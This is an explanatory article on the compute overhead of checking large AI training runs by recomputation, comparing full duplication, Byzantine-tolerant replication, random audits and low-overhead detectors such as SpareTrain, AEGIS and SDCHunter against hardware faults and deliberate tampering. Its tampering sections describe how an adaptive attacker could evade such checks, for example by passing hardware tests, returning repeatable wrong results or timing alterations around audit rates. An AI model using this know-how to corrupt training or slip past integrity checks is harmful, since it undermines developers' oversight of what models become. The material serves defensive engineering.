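# The compute cost of redundant execution and random audits in large AI training runs

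## What does it mean to check a training run by recomputing it?

Recomputation means running a piece of a computation again from the same inputs and comparing the two results. Companies that train large AI models use it to find wrong results that produced no error message. Hardware can't do new work while it repeats old work, so an operator has to decide how much to repeat and which parts. Some run everything two or three times. It takes less compute to repeat only selected parts, such as those that look suspicious, or to audit randomly chosen steps once their results are final. These checks reduce training speed by anywhere from under one per cent to about two thirds. How much they help depends on the source of the wrong results, which may be a defective chip or a person who has taken control of some of the machines and wants the finished model to differ from what its owners intended.

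### One training step

For the purposes of training, a language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training improves the weights in small increments called training steps. In each step, every accelerator (the specialised chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic) runs its share of a batch of text through the model to obtain predictions. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass, the accelerator uses the errors in those predictions to compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows, for every weight, in which direction and how strongly a change would reduce the error. The accelerators then exchange and combine their gradients and use the result to update the weights. The work of one accelerator during one training step is a device-step.

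Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split them into pieces. *Checkmate* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each stage of the model has its own group of GPUs. The GPUs in a group hold identical copies of the stage and process different data. They then combine their gradients through an operation called AllReduce, which gives every GPU in the group the same result. As *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains, all workers must finish this exchange before the next step can begin, so the whole cluster runs at the speed of its slowest worker.

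The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training from that point. It contains the model's weights and the records kept by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, according to *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025), so a checkpoint holds roughly three numbers per weight. If something goes wrong, the operator can do a rollback, returning to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there.

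*DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that the weights and the optimizer's records change only in the short update at the end of each step. It uses the forward and backward passes, when both stay fixed, to copy checkpoints out while training continues. This also gives a device-step a definite starting state, which makes it a convenient unit to check. The checker, meaning the device and software that carry out the recomputation, needs the weights from the start of the step, the same share of the data, any intermediate values that neighbouring devices sent, and the same random settings. It repeats the work and compares the gradient. Two correct results may differ slightly through rounding, so some checks accept a small difference, called the tolerance.

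### How one wrong value reaches every device

Suppose *n* copies of the model each contribute a gradient, and the exchange averages them:

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If one device gets an entry wrong by an amount *e*, the average is wrong by *e/n*, and every copy applies that wrong average to its weights. Averaging over a thousand copies reduces a small error to a thousandth of its size, but an infinite value stays infinite. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces one fault to a matrix multiplication on a single GPU that occasionally returned a near-zero value, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. Meta (2025) describes a similar problem with NaN ("not a number", the marker a computer uses for an undefined result). Once one accelerator produces a NaN, later computations carry it through the training step to the host machine and eventually to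 the entire cluster.

A wrong value that stays within the normal numerical range is harder to deal with. After the exchange, all copies of the weights contain the same error, so comparing them does not reveal it. The error also persists, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and every later checkpoint contains the damage. Meta's engineers write that the effects of such corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to become visible, while training appears to make progress. It is therefore best to catch a wrong gradient before the exchange or, failing that, by recomputing from a state saved before the error.

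### Faults and tampering

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. The cause is usually a defect in the silicon, and whether the defect produces errors depends on the data being processed and on the chip's temperature, voltage and age. Such faults are rare on any one device but a routine problem across thousands.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. They made every operation run in a fixed order, so that healthy machines gave identical results and any difference had to come from the fault. The errors came in bursts, and their pattern differed from machine to machine. One model's weights matched those of its healthy counterpart for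 about 450 steps, then diverged quickly. Lei and colleagues also found that errors were irregular. They ran the same small training program fifty times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run diverged.

A fault like this is erratic, but checking for it doesn't change how often it occurs. An operator can estimate the fault rate from past runs, test machines before use (though tests can miss faults that rarely show), and expect steady sampling of the work to catch a recurring fault eventually. Repeating the work often corrects the error too. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) used a lightweight test to flag harmful weight updates and then recomputed the most recent training step, which effectively limited the damage in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights.

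None of those advantages applies to deliberate tampering. An attacker who controls a machine chooses which step to alter and by how much. He can let the machine work correctly during a hardware test, and if the operator repeats the suspicious work on the same machine, it can return the same wrong answer. Past frequency is no guide either, because he may tamper once in a run or a thousand times, depending on how likely the checks are to catch him. The operator therefore has to plan for the attacker's best choice, whereas planning for the average was enough for faults.

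A developer could use less compute by watching the training loss, the running measure of the model's prediction error, and investigating when it jumps. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, consider crude damage to the weights easy to spot this way, since developers log the loss at each checkpoint. Smaller errors can be harder to spot. In the pre-training experiments of Ma and colleagues, the loss on all the faulty machines was nearly identical to that on the healthy one, even as the weights drifted apart. However, most of the affected models were also about as good as the healthy ones. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, the errors changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data would have. The only severe failure was a loss spike near the end of a fine-tuning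 run, which left a model with zero accuracy on its task. These errors were accidents caused by defective chips, so the experiments cannot show how much harm a careful person could do deliberately without visibly changing the loss.

### Who might tamper, and what the attacker can do

Published threat assessments treat sabotage of training as a serious possibility, with reservations. Banerjee and Aarne define model sabotage as attacks that degrade a model's capabilities. They rate states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems, and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. Their report does not cover attacks on the training infrastructure itself, but they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China. They also think states are unlikely to spend heavily on sabotage at current levels of capability. *Superintelligence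 Strategy* (2025) lists covert sabotage among the ways a state might stop a rival's AI project. For example, hackers could quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The paper compares such sabotage with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

There is at least one alleged case, on a much smaller scale. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars), claiming he had tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with the allocation of resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said its official projects were unaffected, and the court had not yet heard the case.

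Checks should be designed for an adaptive attacker, who knows the checking scheme and adjusts his behaviour to it. He knows the audit rate *q*, which is the probability that the operator recomputes a given step or device-step. He controls some of the devices or the software on them, and may also control a fraction β of the possible checkers, called the compromised share. The operator randomly draws the steps to recompute only after the results are final, and the attacker cannot see those draws.

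It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the full scheme, because an insider could well know it and a defence that works only while its design stays secret is fragile. He could also plausibly keep his foothold for a whole run. The same institute's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that state-sponsored Chinese groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years, and warns that attackers may alter hardware before anyone installs it. The operator needs to keep only the random draws secret from him, and random audits depend entirely on that secrecy.

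In the cases above, the owner of the run is honest, but in other research the owner is the suspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how one state could check another's declared training, partly by re-running some of the declared work on separately secured chips. This problem is harder because the state being checked supplies the code, the data and the records. The paper lists detecting code and data made to fool such partial re-runs among the open research challenges.

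Recomputation also cannot detect poisoned training data. It checks only that the devices did the prescribed arithmetic on the prescribed inputs, so if someone has planted harmful text in the data, an honest recomputation will reproduce the harmful gradient exactly. Banerjee and Aarne consider such data poisoning the main route to a compromised model, ahead of direct interference with the weights, so an operator who recomputed everything would still need other defences.

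### An example run and three measures

The worked examples all use a hypothetical run in which 10,000 GPUs train for 90 days and complete 100,000 training steps. The run uses 21.6 million GPU-hours and consists of one billion device-steps. Each training step takes about 78 seconds and uses 216 GPU-hours.

The figures are illustrative but plausible. Lei and colleagues worked with training jobs of around 10,000 GPUs, and they cite Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,000. The largest clusters of 2026 are much bigger. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, commented on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that recent large runs lasted up to 90 days and that durations were growing by about 30 per cent a year. A real run may also divide the same work into more, shorter steps. Recomputing a single step then takes less compute, but auditing at a given rate still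 takes the same share of the run's compute.

The throughput overhead of checking is the share of training speed lost compared with the same run unchecked. If checking adds a fraction *x* to the work and the same devices do the extra work, the run takes 1 + *x* times as long, so the overhead is *x*/(1 + *x*), which is less than *x*.

| Extra work | Length of the example run | Throughput overhead |
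|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 days | 1.0% |
| 10% | 99 days | 9.1% |
| 100% | 180 days | 50% |

If the operator buys additional GPUs for the checking, the run still takes 90 days, and checking uses the same share of the larger pool's compute. These estimates assume that the extra work causes no waiting. If one of the 10,000 GPUs repeats its device-step before passing on its gradient, it adds only a ten-thousandth to the work of that step, but the other 9,999 have to wait and the step can take up to twice as long. Designers therefore try to run checks on spare devices or at times when a GPU would be idle anyway.

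Recomputation gives the operator a detection probability, which is the chance that at least one check exposes tampering before the run ends. This probability depends on both the checking scheme and the attack. At an audit rate of one per cent, with a checker that never errs, an attacker who alters a single device-step has a 99 per cent chance of escaping, while an attacker who has to alter many has a much smaller chance. A detection figure therefore means little without the number of tampered steps. Figures from studies of hardware faults also mean little here, since faults are not designed to avoid the check.

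The delay before detection also matters, because every step after a tampered one builds on altered weights, and the operator has to roll back to a checkpoint older than the tampering. In the example run, a delay of 1,000 steps means repeating 21.6 hours of training, or 216,000 GPU-hours, which is one per cent of the run. A delay of two weeks, the short end of the "weeks or months" that Meta gives for subtle corruption, would mean repeating about 15,600 steps, or 16 per cent of the run. The operator would also need a checkpoint from more than two weeks earlier, and would not have one if it kept only the most recent.

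## What does it cost to run everything two or three times?

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) means doing every computation twice and comparing the two results. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which, so the operator has to discard both and repeat the work. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third run. If one result differs, the system uses the result the other two agree on and training continues. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of fault patterns in data-centre GPUs, detecting an error takes twice the compute and correcting it takes three times the compute.

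Those figures hold if every GPU computes all the time. The example run would then take 180 days with DMR and 270 days with TMR, at a third of the original throughput. But GPUs spend much of a training step waiting for data from one another, and a second copy that runs in those gaps slows the run far less. Whether a copy run this way is good enough depends on which device runs it.

### The same device or another one

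Repeating an operation on the same GPU is convenient, because the inputs are already in its memory and nothing has to cross the network. How well it catches faults depends on how often the GPU fails. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 23 ByteDance GPUs that had produced silent errors and replayed the training work that had raised the alarm. The worst GPUs failed in every replay, and the least error-prone failed at a rate of about one in a hundred million. When a fault is that rare, the second run will almost certainly be right, so the results won't match and the fault is detected. A GPU that is wrong every time may make the same mistake twice, and the repeat would then miss it.

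An attacker who controls the GPU can deliberately produce such a match, so detecting tampering requires running the second copy on another device, preferably one the attacker is unlikely to control.

Zheng and colleagues' diagnosis system duplicates work only after something has gone wrong. It splits the cluster into two halves, feeds both the same data and compares fingerprints of the values that pass between pipeline stages. If the fingerprints differ, one half contains a faulty GPU. The comparison needs bitwise reproducible training, and taking fingerprints slows the run, much more so at finer levels of detail. In their tests, taking fingerprints only where GPUs communicate added 4.3 per cent to the running time. Taking them at every layer of the model added 36.6 per cent, and taking them after every kernel (a single small program that the GPU executes) added 684 per cent. An operator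 can start with fingerprints only where GPUs communicate, which is enough to show whether two copies differ, and look more closely after a mismatch.

Running two full copies on separate devices halves throughput even if the GPUs are often idle, because the second set also has to wait for its own communication. Idle time mainly reduces the overhead of checks that run on the original device, where protection against tampering is weakest.

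### Several dishonest workers

If an attacker may control more than one device, two copies are not enough, since he could control both. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) worked out how many copies are needed. They consider a trusted coordinator that divides the data among *n* workers, up to *f* of which may return arbitrary results. They measure the overhead by computation efficiency, the number of gradients used in the weight update divided by the number the workers compute. Ordinary training has an efficiency of 1.

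If at most *f* workers are dishonest, the coordinator can detect tampering by giving every piece to *f* + 1 workers. At least one of them is honest, so an altered gradient always produces a mismatch. Efficiency is then 1/(*f* + 1). To correct the error, the coordinator needs 2*f* + 1 copies so that honest results are always in the majority, and efficiency falls to 1/(2*f* + 1). With *f* = 1, these efficiencies are 1/2 and 1/3, the same as for DMR and TMR. *DRACO* (2018) also corrects errors. Each worker computes several gradients and sends an encoded combination of them, from which the coordinator recovers the exact sum whatever the dishonest workers send.

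| Dishonest workers (*f*) | Copies to detect | Length of the example run | Copies to correct | Length of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 180 days | 3 | 270 days |
| 2 | 3 | 270 days | 5 | 450 days |
| 5 | 6 | 540 days | 11 | 990 days |
| 10 | 11 | 990 days | 21 | 1,890 days |

In one of Gupta and Vaidya's schemes, the coordinator starts with *f* + 1 copies of each piece and asks *f* more workers to compute a piece only when its copies differ. The majority then shows the right gradient and which workers sent a wrong one, and the coordinator excludes those workers from the rest of the run. Each correction removes at least one dishonest worker, so there can be at most *f* corrections, and over a long run the average efficiency is effectively at least 1/(*f* + 1). No scheme with a fixed pattern of checks can guarantee a correct result and exceed that efficiency in every step,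 so the same paper also proposes checking at random.

These bounds assume the worst case, in which all the dishonest workers might receive the same piece of data. If an attacker held 100 of the example run's 10,000 GPUs, guaranteed detection would take 101 copies of everything and the run would last about 25 years. Full replication is practical only if the operator can count *f* in units larger than single chips. The operator might run two copies at two sites with different administrators and assume that the attacker has compromised only one. Two copies are then enough for detection, provided that assumption holds.

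### Why the measured loss is smaller

A GPU in a large training job is idle for much of each step while it waits for gradients and intermediate values to travel between machines, or for a neighbouring pipeline stage to deliver its input. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Seoul National University, reports that the computing cores were busy for 32 per cent of the step with Mistral-Large and 21 per cent with Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Communication between machines took up more than half of the step in both cases.

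This idle time changes the arithmetic. If the cores compute for a share *c* of the step and the system repeats every operation immediately, without repeating the communication, the extra work adds only a fraction *c* to the step, and the throughput overhead is

*c* / (1 + *c*)

which comes to 50 per cent only when *c* = 1. For Mistral-Large the formula gives 24 per cent and for Llama-4-Scout 17 per cent. The measured losses from this naive form of duplication were 24 to 28 per cent and 18 to 20 per cent, so the formula comes close and errs slightly on the low side. Applied to a third run on the same device, it gives 39 and 29 per cent in place of the textbook 67. No measurement backs these last two figures, and they assume that a third run behaves like the second.

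### How SpareTrain hides the second run

Park and colleagues cut the loss further by using work that the GPU already does twice and moving the rest of the checking into the idle periods.

The repeated work comes from a memory-saving technique called activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to the saved copies of the model that an operator returns to after a failure. Activations are intermediate values that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs again. According to *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026), from the developers of the widely used PyTorch training library, the activations of frontier models with long inputs routinely take up more memory than the weights and the optimizer's records combined. The standard solution is to keep some activations, discard the rest and recompute them during the backward pass.

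Suppose a segment of the model consists of four operations, F₁ to F₄. The GPU keeps the input of F₁ and the output of F₄ and discards the values in between. When the backward pass reaches the segment, the GPU runs F₁, F₂ and F₃ again to recover those values, so three of the four operations already run twice in training without error checks. SpareTrain also runs F₄ a second time and compares its output with the one the GPU kept. An error in any of the four operations, in either run, will normally change that final output, so one comparison covers the segment. This adds one operation instead of the four that naive duplication would add. Lei and colleagues use the same recomputation as one of the checks in their production system. If the last operation involves communication that the GPU would have to repeat, and that communication takes longer than the reuse saves, SpareTrain instead runs each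 operation twice in a row.

Training doesn't naturally repeat the backward operations. SpareTrain runs them once, continues training, and checks them later, while the GPU is waiting for data from elsewhere. The check has to finish before the weights change at the end of the step. If it finds a mismatch, the operator can discard the step and run it again.

Postponing a check takes memory, because the GPU must keep the inputs and the original results until it makes the comparison. Park and colleagues reduce the amount by postponing the checks on several neighbouring operations and replaying those operations as one block. Rechecking four forward operations and their four backward counterparts one by one would require keeping 14 arrays of numbers. Replaying them as a block requires only the arrays at the block's edges and the four weight gradients, eight arrays in all.

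A planner decides which check goes where. Before training starts, the system runs the job briefly to measure how long each operation takes, how much memory it needs, and when the idle periods fall. It then rewrites the training code in three passes:

1. It assigns to the reuse method every operation that activation checkpointing already repeats.
2. It picks blocks of operations to postpone into the long waits between pipeline stages, subject to the free memory and the length of the wait. In Park and colleagues' own illustration there are 6 units of free memory and 5 units of idle time. The block that would save the most time needs 8 units of memory, the next best takes 6 units of time, and the planner settles for a smaller one that fits both limits.
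3. It puts the remaining operations in a queue and fits them one at a time into whatever gaps are left. If the queue outgrows the memory available, the planner takes out the shortest operations and has the GPU repeat them on the spot, which costs the least time.

Llama-4-Scout needs an additional step because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The length of some operations therefore depends on the data, and the planner cannot determine it in advance. For such models, SpareTrain does the third pass while training runs.

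### What Park and colleagues measured

The tests used up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with three models and three limits on memory per GPU. The table gives throughput in tokens (word fragments) per second at the largest batch size tested in each setting. Brackets show the share lost compared with the unprotected run. Llama-4-Scout did not fit into 80 GB.

| Model | Memory per GPU | Unprotected | Naive duplication | SpareTrain |
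|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 GB | 262 | 192 (27%) | 252 (4%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 94 GB | 376 | 247 (34%) | 324 (14%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 141 GB | 445 | 296 (33%) | 398 (11%) |
| Mistral-Large | 80 GB | 138 | 100 (28%) | 129 (7%) |
| Mistral-Large | 94 GB | 163 | 120 (26%) | 144 (12%) |
| Mistral-Large | 141 GB | 188 | 139 (26%) | 166 (12%) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 94 GB | 318 | 257 (19%) | 292 (8%) |
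| Llama-4-Scout | 141 GB | 353 | 284 (20%) | 330 (7%) |

Park and colleagues summarise the overhead as 3 to 14 per cent and the gain over naive duplication as 12 to 35 per cent. If the example run behaved the same way, it would take 93 to 105 days with every operation checked, compared with 180 days for DMR on fully busy GPUs.

The smallest overhead is for Llama-3-70B with 80 GB per GPU. With so little memory, the model has to be spread over more pipeline stages, so the GPUs spend more time waiting and can run more of the checks during that time. The waiting also slows the unchecked run. With 94 GB per GPU, the fully checked run processes 324 tokens per second, well ahead of the unchecked run at 80 GB. A low overhead can therefore indicate a poorly used cluster, and an operator comparing schemes should also look at absolute speed.

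This matters for larger runs, because companies work hard to eliminate idle time in them, for example by overlapping communication with computation. If a well-tuned job kept its cores busy for 80 per cent of each step, the formula above would give 44 per cent for naive duplication, and SpareTrain would have little idle time to use. SpareTrain has also run on only 32 GPUs, 0.3 per cent of the 10,000 in the example, and in a large cluster one GPU whose check overruns its idle gap delays all the others. The extra arithmetic also uses electricity, which a measure of speed doesn't include.

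Park and colleagues describe the result as complete detection of silent errors, which is fair for faults that do not repeat exactly. But both runs use the same GPU, so the claim does not cover a chip with a constant defect or a machine under an attacker's control. Guarding against tampering would require doing the second run on a different machine. GPUs that hold the same pipeline stage already have the same weights, so one could in principle check another's work while idle, but sending it the other's inputs would add traffic to the network, which is already the busiest part of the system.

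*TrainSDC* (2026), a study of how hardware errors affect training, groups SpareTrain with the defences that carry the overhead of redundant execution. The alternatives it lists have less overhead, but they either check only coarse signals or cover only selected computations.

### When does a third copy pay?

A third copy lets training continue through an error, so its value depends on how often errors occur and how long a rollback takes. Lei and colleagues counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, the example run would have about 11 incidents without duplication. That agrees with an estimate from Google's Gemini team, cited in *TrainSDC*, of one event every one to two weeks, or 6 to 13 in 90 days. Running two copies of everything doubles the GPU-hours, so the expected number rises to about 22.

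Let *t* be the time for one unprotected step (78 seconds in the example), *R* the time it takes to remove a faulty device and restart, and *p* the probability that a step goes wrong. DMR spends 2*t* on every attempt, and a failed attempt costs *R* on top. The average time per completed step is (2*t* + *pR*)/(1 − *p*), against 3*t* for TMR. The third copy is worth having when

*p* > *t* / (*R* + 3*t*)

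If a restart takes an hour, TMR breaks even with DMR when incidents affect about 2 per cent of steps. That is some 2,000 incidents in the run's 100,000 steps, around 90 times the expected 22. At the measured rate, DMR would lose about 23 hours to repeated steps and restarts, while a permanent third copy would add 90 days. With 22 incidents, TMR would break even only if each one stopped the whole cluster for about four days.

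An attacker could cause a mismatch in every step, which would stop a run under plain DMR from making any progress. The operator can handle this with less compute than a permanent third copy by using Gupta and Vaidya's method, which runs the third copy on another device only after a mismatch. Repeating the affected work takes at most 78 seconds, the time for a whole step, and a vote among the three devices identifies the one to remove. The attacker then loses a machine each time he interferes, provided he doesn't control two of the three devices that vote.

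All of this assumes that DMR compares results immediately. If the comparison came two weeks late, each incident would waste far more than the four days at which a third copy breaks even. An operator who saves money by comparing less often therefore gives up part of the advantage of two copies.

### Copies that guard against crashes

Some clusters may soon run work several times to keep going through crashes, rather than to catch wrong results. When a GPU or server crashes, its share of the gradient is missing and the whole job has to stop and restart. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) starts from the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3, about four interruptions a day per thousand eight-GPU servers, or one every three hours with 16,000 GPUs. It extrapolates to one every 30 minutes with 96,000 and one every five minutes with 600,000. At 600,000 GPUs a restart might take over an hour,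 so a run that relied only on saved checkpoints completed no more than a few steps in the paper's simulation.

Ordinary replication solves this by giving every piece of the data to *r* different groups of GPUs. Training continues until all the groups holding any one piece have crashed, but the cluster does *r* times the work. SPARe reduces this work by giving each group *r* pieces in a rotated order. While every group is running, each computes only the first piece on its list, and together they cover the whole batch. After a crash, the surviving groups compute more pieces to fill the gap, and the system reorders their lists to minimize the extra work. With 600 groups and *r* = 20, the run survives 426 crashes on average before it needs a full restart, and it uses about 2.8 times the compute instead of 20 times.

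Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs that crashed every five minutes on average and took an hour to restart. With 600 groups, the best version of ordinary replication took 4.27 times as long as a run without failures, and SPARe took 2.49 times as long. Neither would be worthwhile at the size of the example run. Meta's rate implies about 450 interruptions in 90 days for 10,000 GPUs. Even if each stopped the cluster for an hour, the lost time would total 19 days, much less than the 90 days of cluster time that a second copy would use.

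SPARe uses two to three times the compute, much like DMR and TMR, but it does not protect against altered results. It updates the weights as soon as it has one copy of every gradient, without comparing copies, so a compromised machine that delivers a wrong gradient on time is treated as healthy. Ordinary replication computes every gradient several times, so an operator already using it could compare the copies with little extra overhead, provided the results are bitwise reproducible. In the simulated cluster with 600 groups, keeping those extra copies for comparison would mean giving up SPARe's 42 per cent saving in training time.

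## How are errors caught today for about one per cent of throughput?

Most companies that have described their safeguards against faulty chips do the work once, rather than duplicating the whole run. They monitor a signal that takes little compute and usually changes when a result is wrong, and recompute only the work where the signal suggests an error. If the signal adds a fraction *s* to the work and the system repeats a fraction *r* of it, the extra work is *s* + *r*, and both fractions can be well under one per cent. This method misses errors that leave the signal unchanged, which full duplication would catch.

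*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google does this for whole training steps. The system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums (short numbers computed from the data) for each chip to find where the error arose. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats turned out to be hardware corruption. At those rates, the example run would repeat 250 steps, or 5.4 hours of training, and find 15 real errors.

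On earlier runs, Google's engineers could need many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to roll back many steps. Now the system identifies a faulty chip within a few minutes. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first generation of these models, describes running test programs on idle machines as another precaution.

The 6 per cent figure is the share of alarms that were real. It does not measure recall, the share of real errors that raise an alarm. Google has not published its recall, and Zheng and colleagues note that it has not disclosed the details of its method.

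### Signals from the whole training step

The detector that Altenbernd and colleagues built also works on whole steps, and its code is public. It tracks the size of the weight update, because a corrupted gradient tends to produce a sudden jump in that size, followed by a temporary rise in the loss. The detector flags a step when

ΔR > μ / (α √ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in update size since the previous step, μ is the average change during the opening phase of training, and ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). A large jump in the gradient norm therefore lowers the threshold. The operator chooses α. A higher value catches more faults but causes more unnecessary recomputation.

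The detector slowed training by 0.5 to 1 per cent. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputing the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs at the chosen setting.

These tests favoured the detector. The team used one GPU, injected faults only into matrix multiplications, chose the places where the faults did most damage, and switched the faults off during recomputation. Each fault flipped a single bit, but in the simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a minority of GPU errors were single-bit flips. Altenbernd and colleagues did not report recall, because many errors fade without doing visible harm.

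*TrainSDC* reports an overhead of 11 to 12 per cent for the same detector on two other small models. The two set-ups differ in models, batch sizes and number of GPUs, so an operator would have to measure the overhead on its own system. The detector did better against large errors than small ones. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, the unprotected Llama model diverged and the protected one finished close to normal, but with ten corrupted values per fault, the detector removed only about 40 per cent of the damage to the model's predictions.

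SDCHunter, the diagnosis system of Zheng and colleagues, starts only after an even plainer signal, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It then replays the work from the latest checkpoint on two halves of the cluster. This first phase takes fewer than 100 steps and identifies a suspect group of machines, so training can resume without them within an hour. Engineers then run the same work on the suspect group and a healthy one, compare the results layer by layer, and find the defective GPU in less than another hour. SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper.

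Replaying the original work matters because many faults appear only with particular operations and data. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs. To make exact replay possible, ByteDance keeps its production training bitwise reproducible at all times, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent.

The team also injected faults to compare SDCHunter with other signals:

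| Signal | Faults found | Average delay in steps | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's records | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter's fingerprints | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Comparison of all intermediate data | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

SDCHunter's fingerprints are far more sensitive than the loss, but in normal operation it doesn't compare them until a person or system notices a problem. The extra sensitivity therefore helps only with faults that have already become visible. The method also assumes that at least one of the replayed copies is healthy. If two copies disagree, SDCHunter adds a third on spare machines and takes a vote.

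Operators have to check during training to catch errors that never become visible. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's replay tests carried significant overhead, that corruption was becoming more frequent as training grew, and that its engineers were already looking for a method with less overhead.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham used a property of matrix multiplication to build error checks into the calculation.

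Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The GPU multiplies them and obtains C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). It can check the result as follows:

1. It adds up each row of C, which gives 41 and 93.
2. It adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
3. It multiplies A by those two sums. The first row gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the second gives 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

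The two routes agree because adding up the columns before or after the multiplication makes no difference. If a faulty chip had written 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97, not 93, which would reveal the error and the row it is in.

The check takes much less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, and the check takes *n*². For *n* = 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096 in the original work, or about 0.02 per cent. The real overhead is higher because the GPU also has to add up the entries and move the data.

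### Why rounding blurs the checksum

The example works perfectly because it uses small whole numbers. But language models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so the GPU has to store 431 as 430 or 432.

Each entry can then be wrong by up to 1 on a healthy chip. If a row has 4,096 entries of that size and the rounding errors are independent, their sum will typically be off by about 37. An error of 10 in one entry would be hard to distinguish from rounding error. A tolerance low enough to catch it would make the operator constantly recompute correct work, while a higher one would miss real faults.

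Lei and colleagues avoided this problem in AEGIS, a system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed together. The matrix units in modern GPUs add up their intermediate results in float32, a 32-bit format, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS computes the row sums from the float32 values, before that rounding. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring float32 numbers are only about 0.00003 apart.

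The team measured the improvement by injecting errors as large as the float32 checksum's typical rounding discrepancy. The float32 version caught 98 per cent of them and the bfloat16 version caught none. The bfloat16 version matched that 98 per cent rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. The bfloat16 version did not locate any faulty GPUs in production.

### How AEGIS checks the rest of the model

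A matrix checksum covers only part of the computation. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, and the first error appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication in only four of them. Altenbernd and colleagues note that Ma and colleagues tried matrix checksums on faulty machines, mostly without success, which suggests that those faults lay elsewhere in the chip.

AEGIS therefore uses a separate check for attention, the operation that determines how much each word draws on the others. Each word's attention weights add up to one, so in the backward pass the column sums of one gradient going into the operation must equal those of a gradient coming out of it. Errors in several earlier calculations would also break this equality, so a single comparison covers all of them.

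For other operations, AEGIS relies on the work that training already repeats to save memory, as SpareTrain does. In the forward pass, the GPU combines all the bits of the output with XOR to make a fingerprint, which changes if any single bit changes. It makes another when it recomputes the output in the backward pass. Healthy hardware gives identical fingerprints, so any mismatch means an error occurred, and no rounding tolerance is needed. As in SpareTrain, one comparison at the end of a chain of operations covers the whole chain.

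SpareTrain runs everything else a second time as well. AEGIS repeats other work only if a checksum looks wrong, in the following steps:

1. The GPU compares the checksum discrepancy with a tolerance based on recent values. If the discrepancy is larger, AEGIS doubles the tolerance for a while and gradually lowers it again when no more alarms follow. This keeps a noisy phase of training from flooding the system with checks.
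2. It saves just enough data to repeat the suspicious part. For a multiplication by the model's weights, this is the row with the largest discrepancy and the corresponding row of the output, since the weights are still in memory.
3. When the GPU is waiting for a neighbouring pipeline stage, it recomputes that row and compares the result bit by bit. A short reserved period at the end of each step handles any checks left over.
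4. If the recomputation confirms the error, AEGIS reports the GPU so that the operator can remove it and roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

Because of the last comparison, rounding noise can cause extra work but not a confirmed false report. This holds only if operations are bitwise reproducible.

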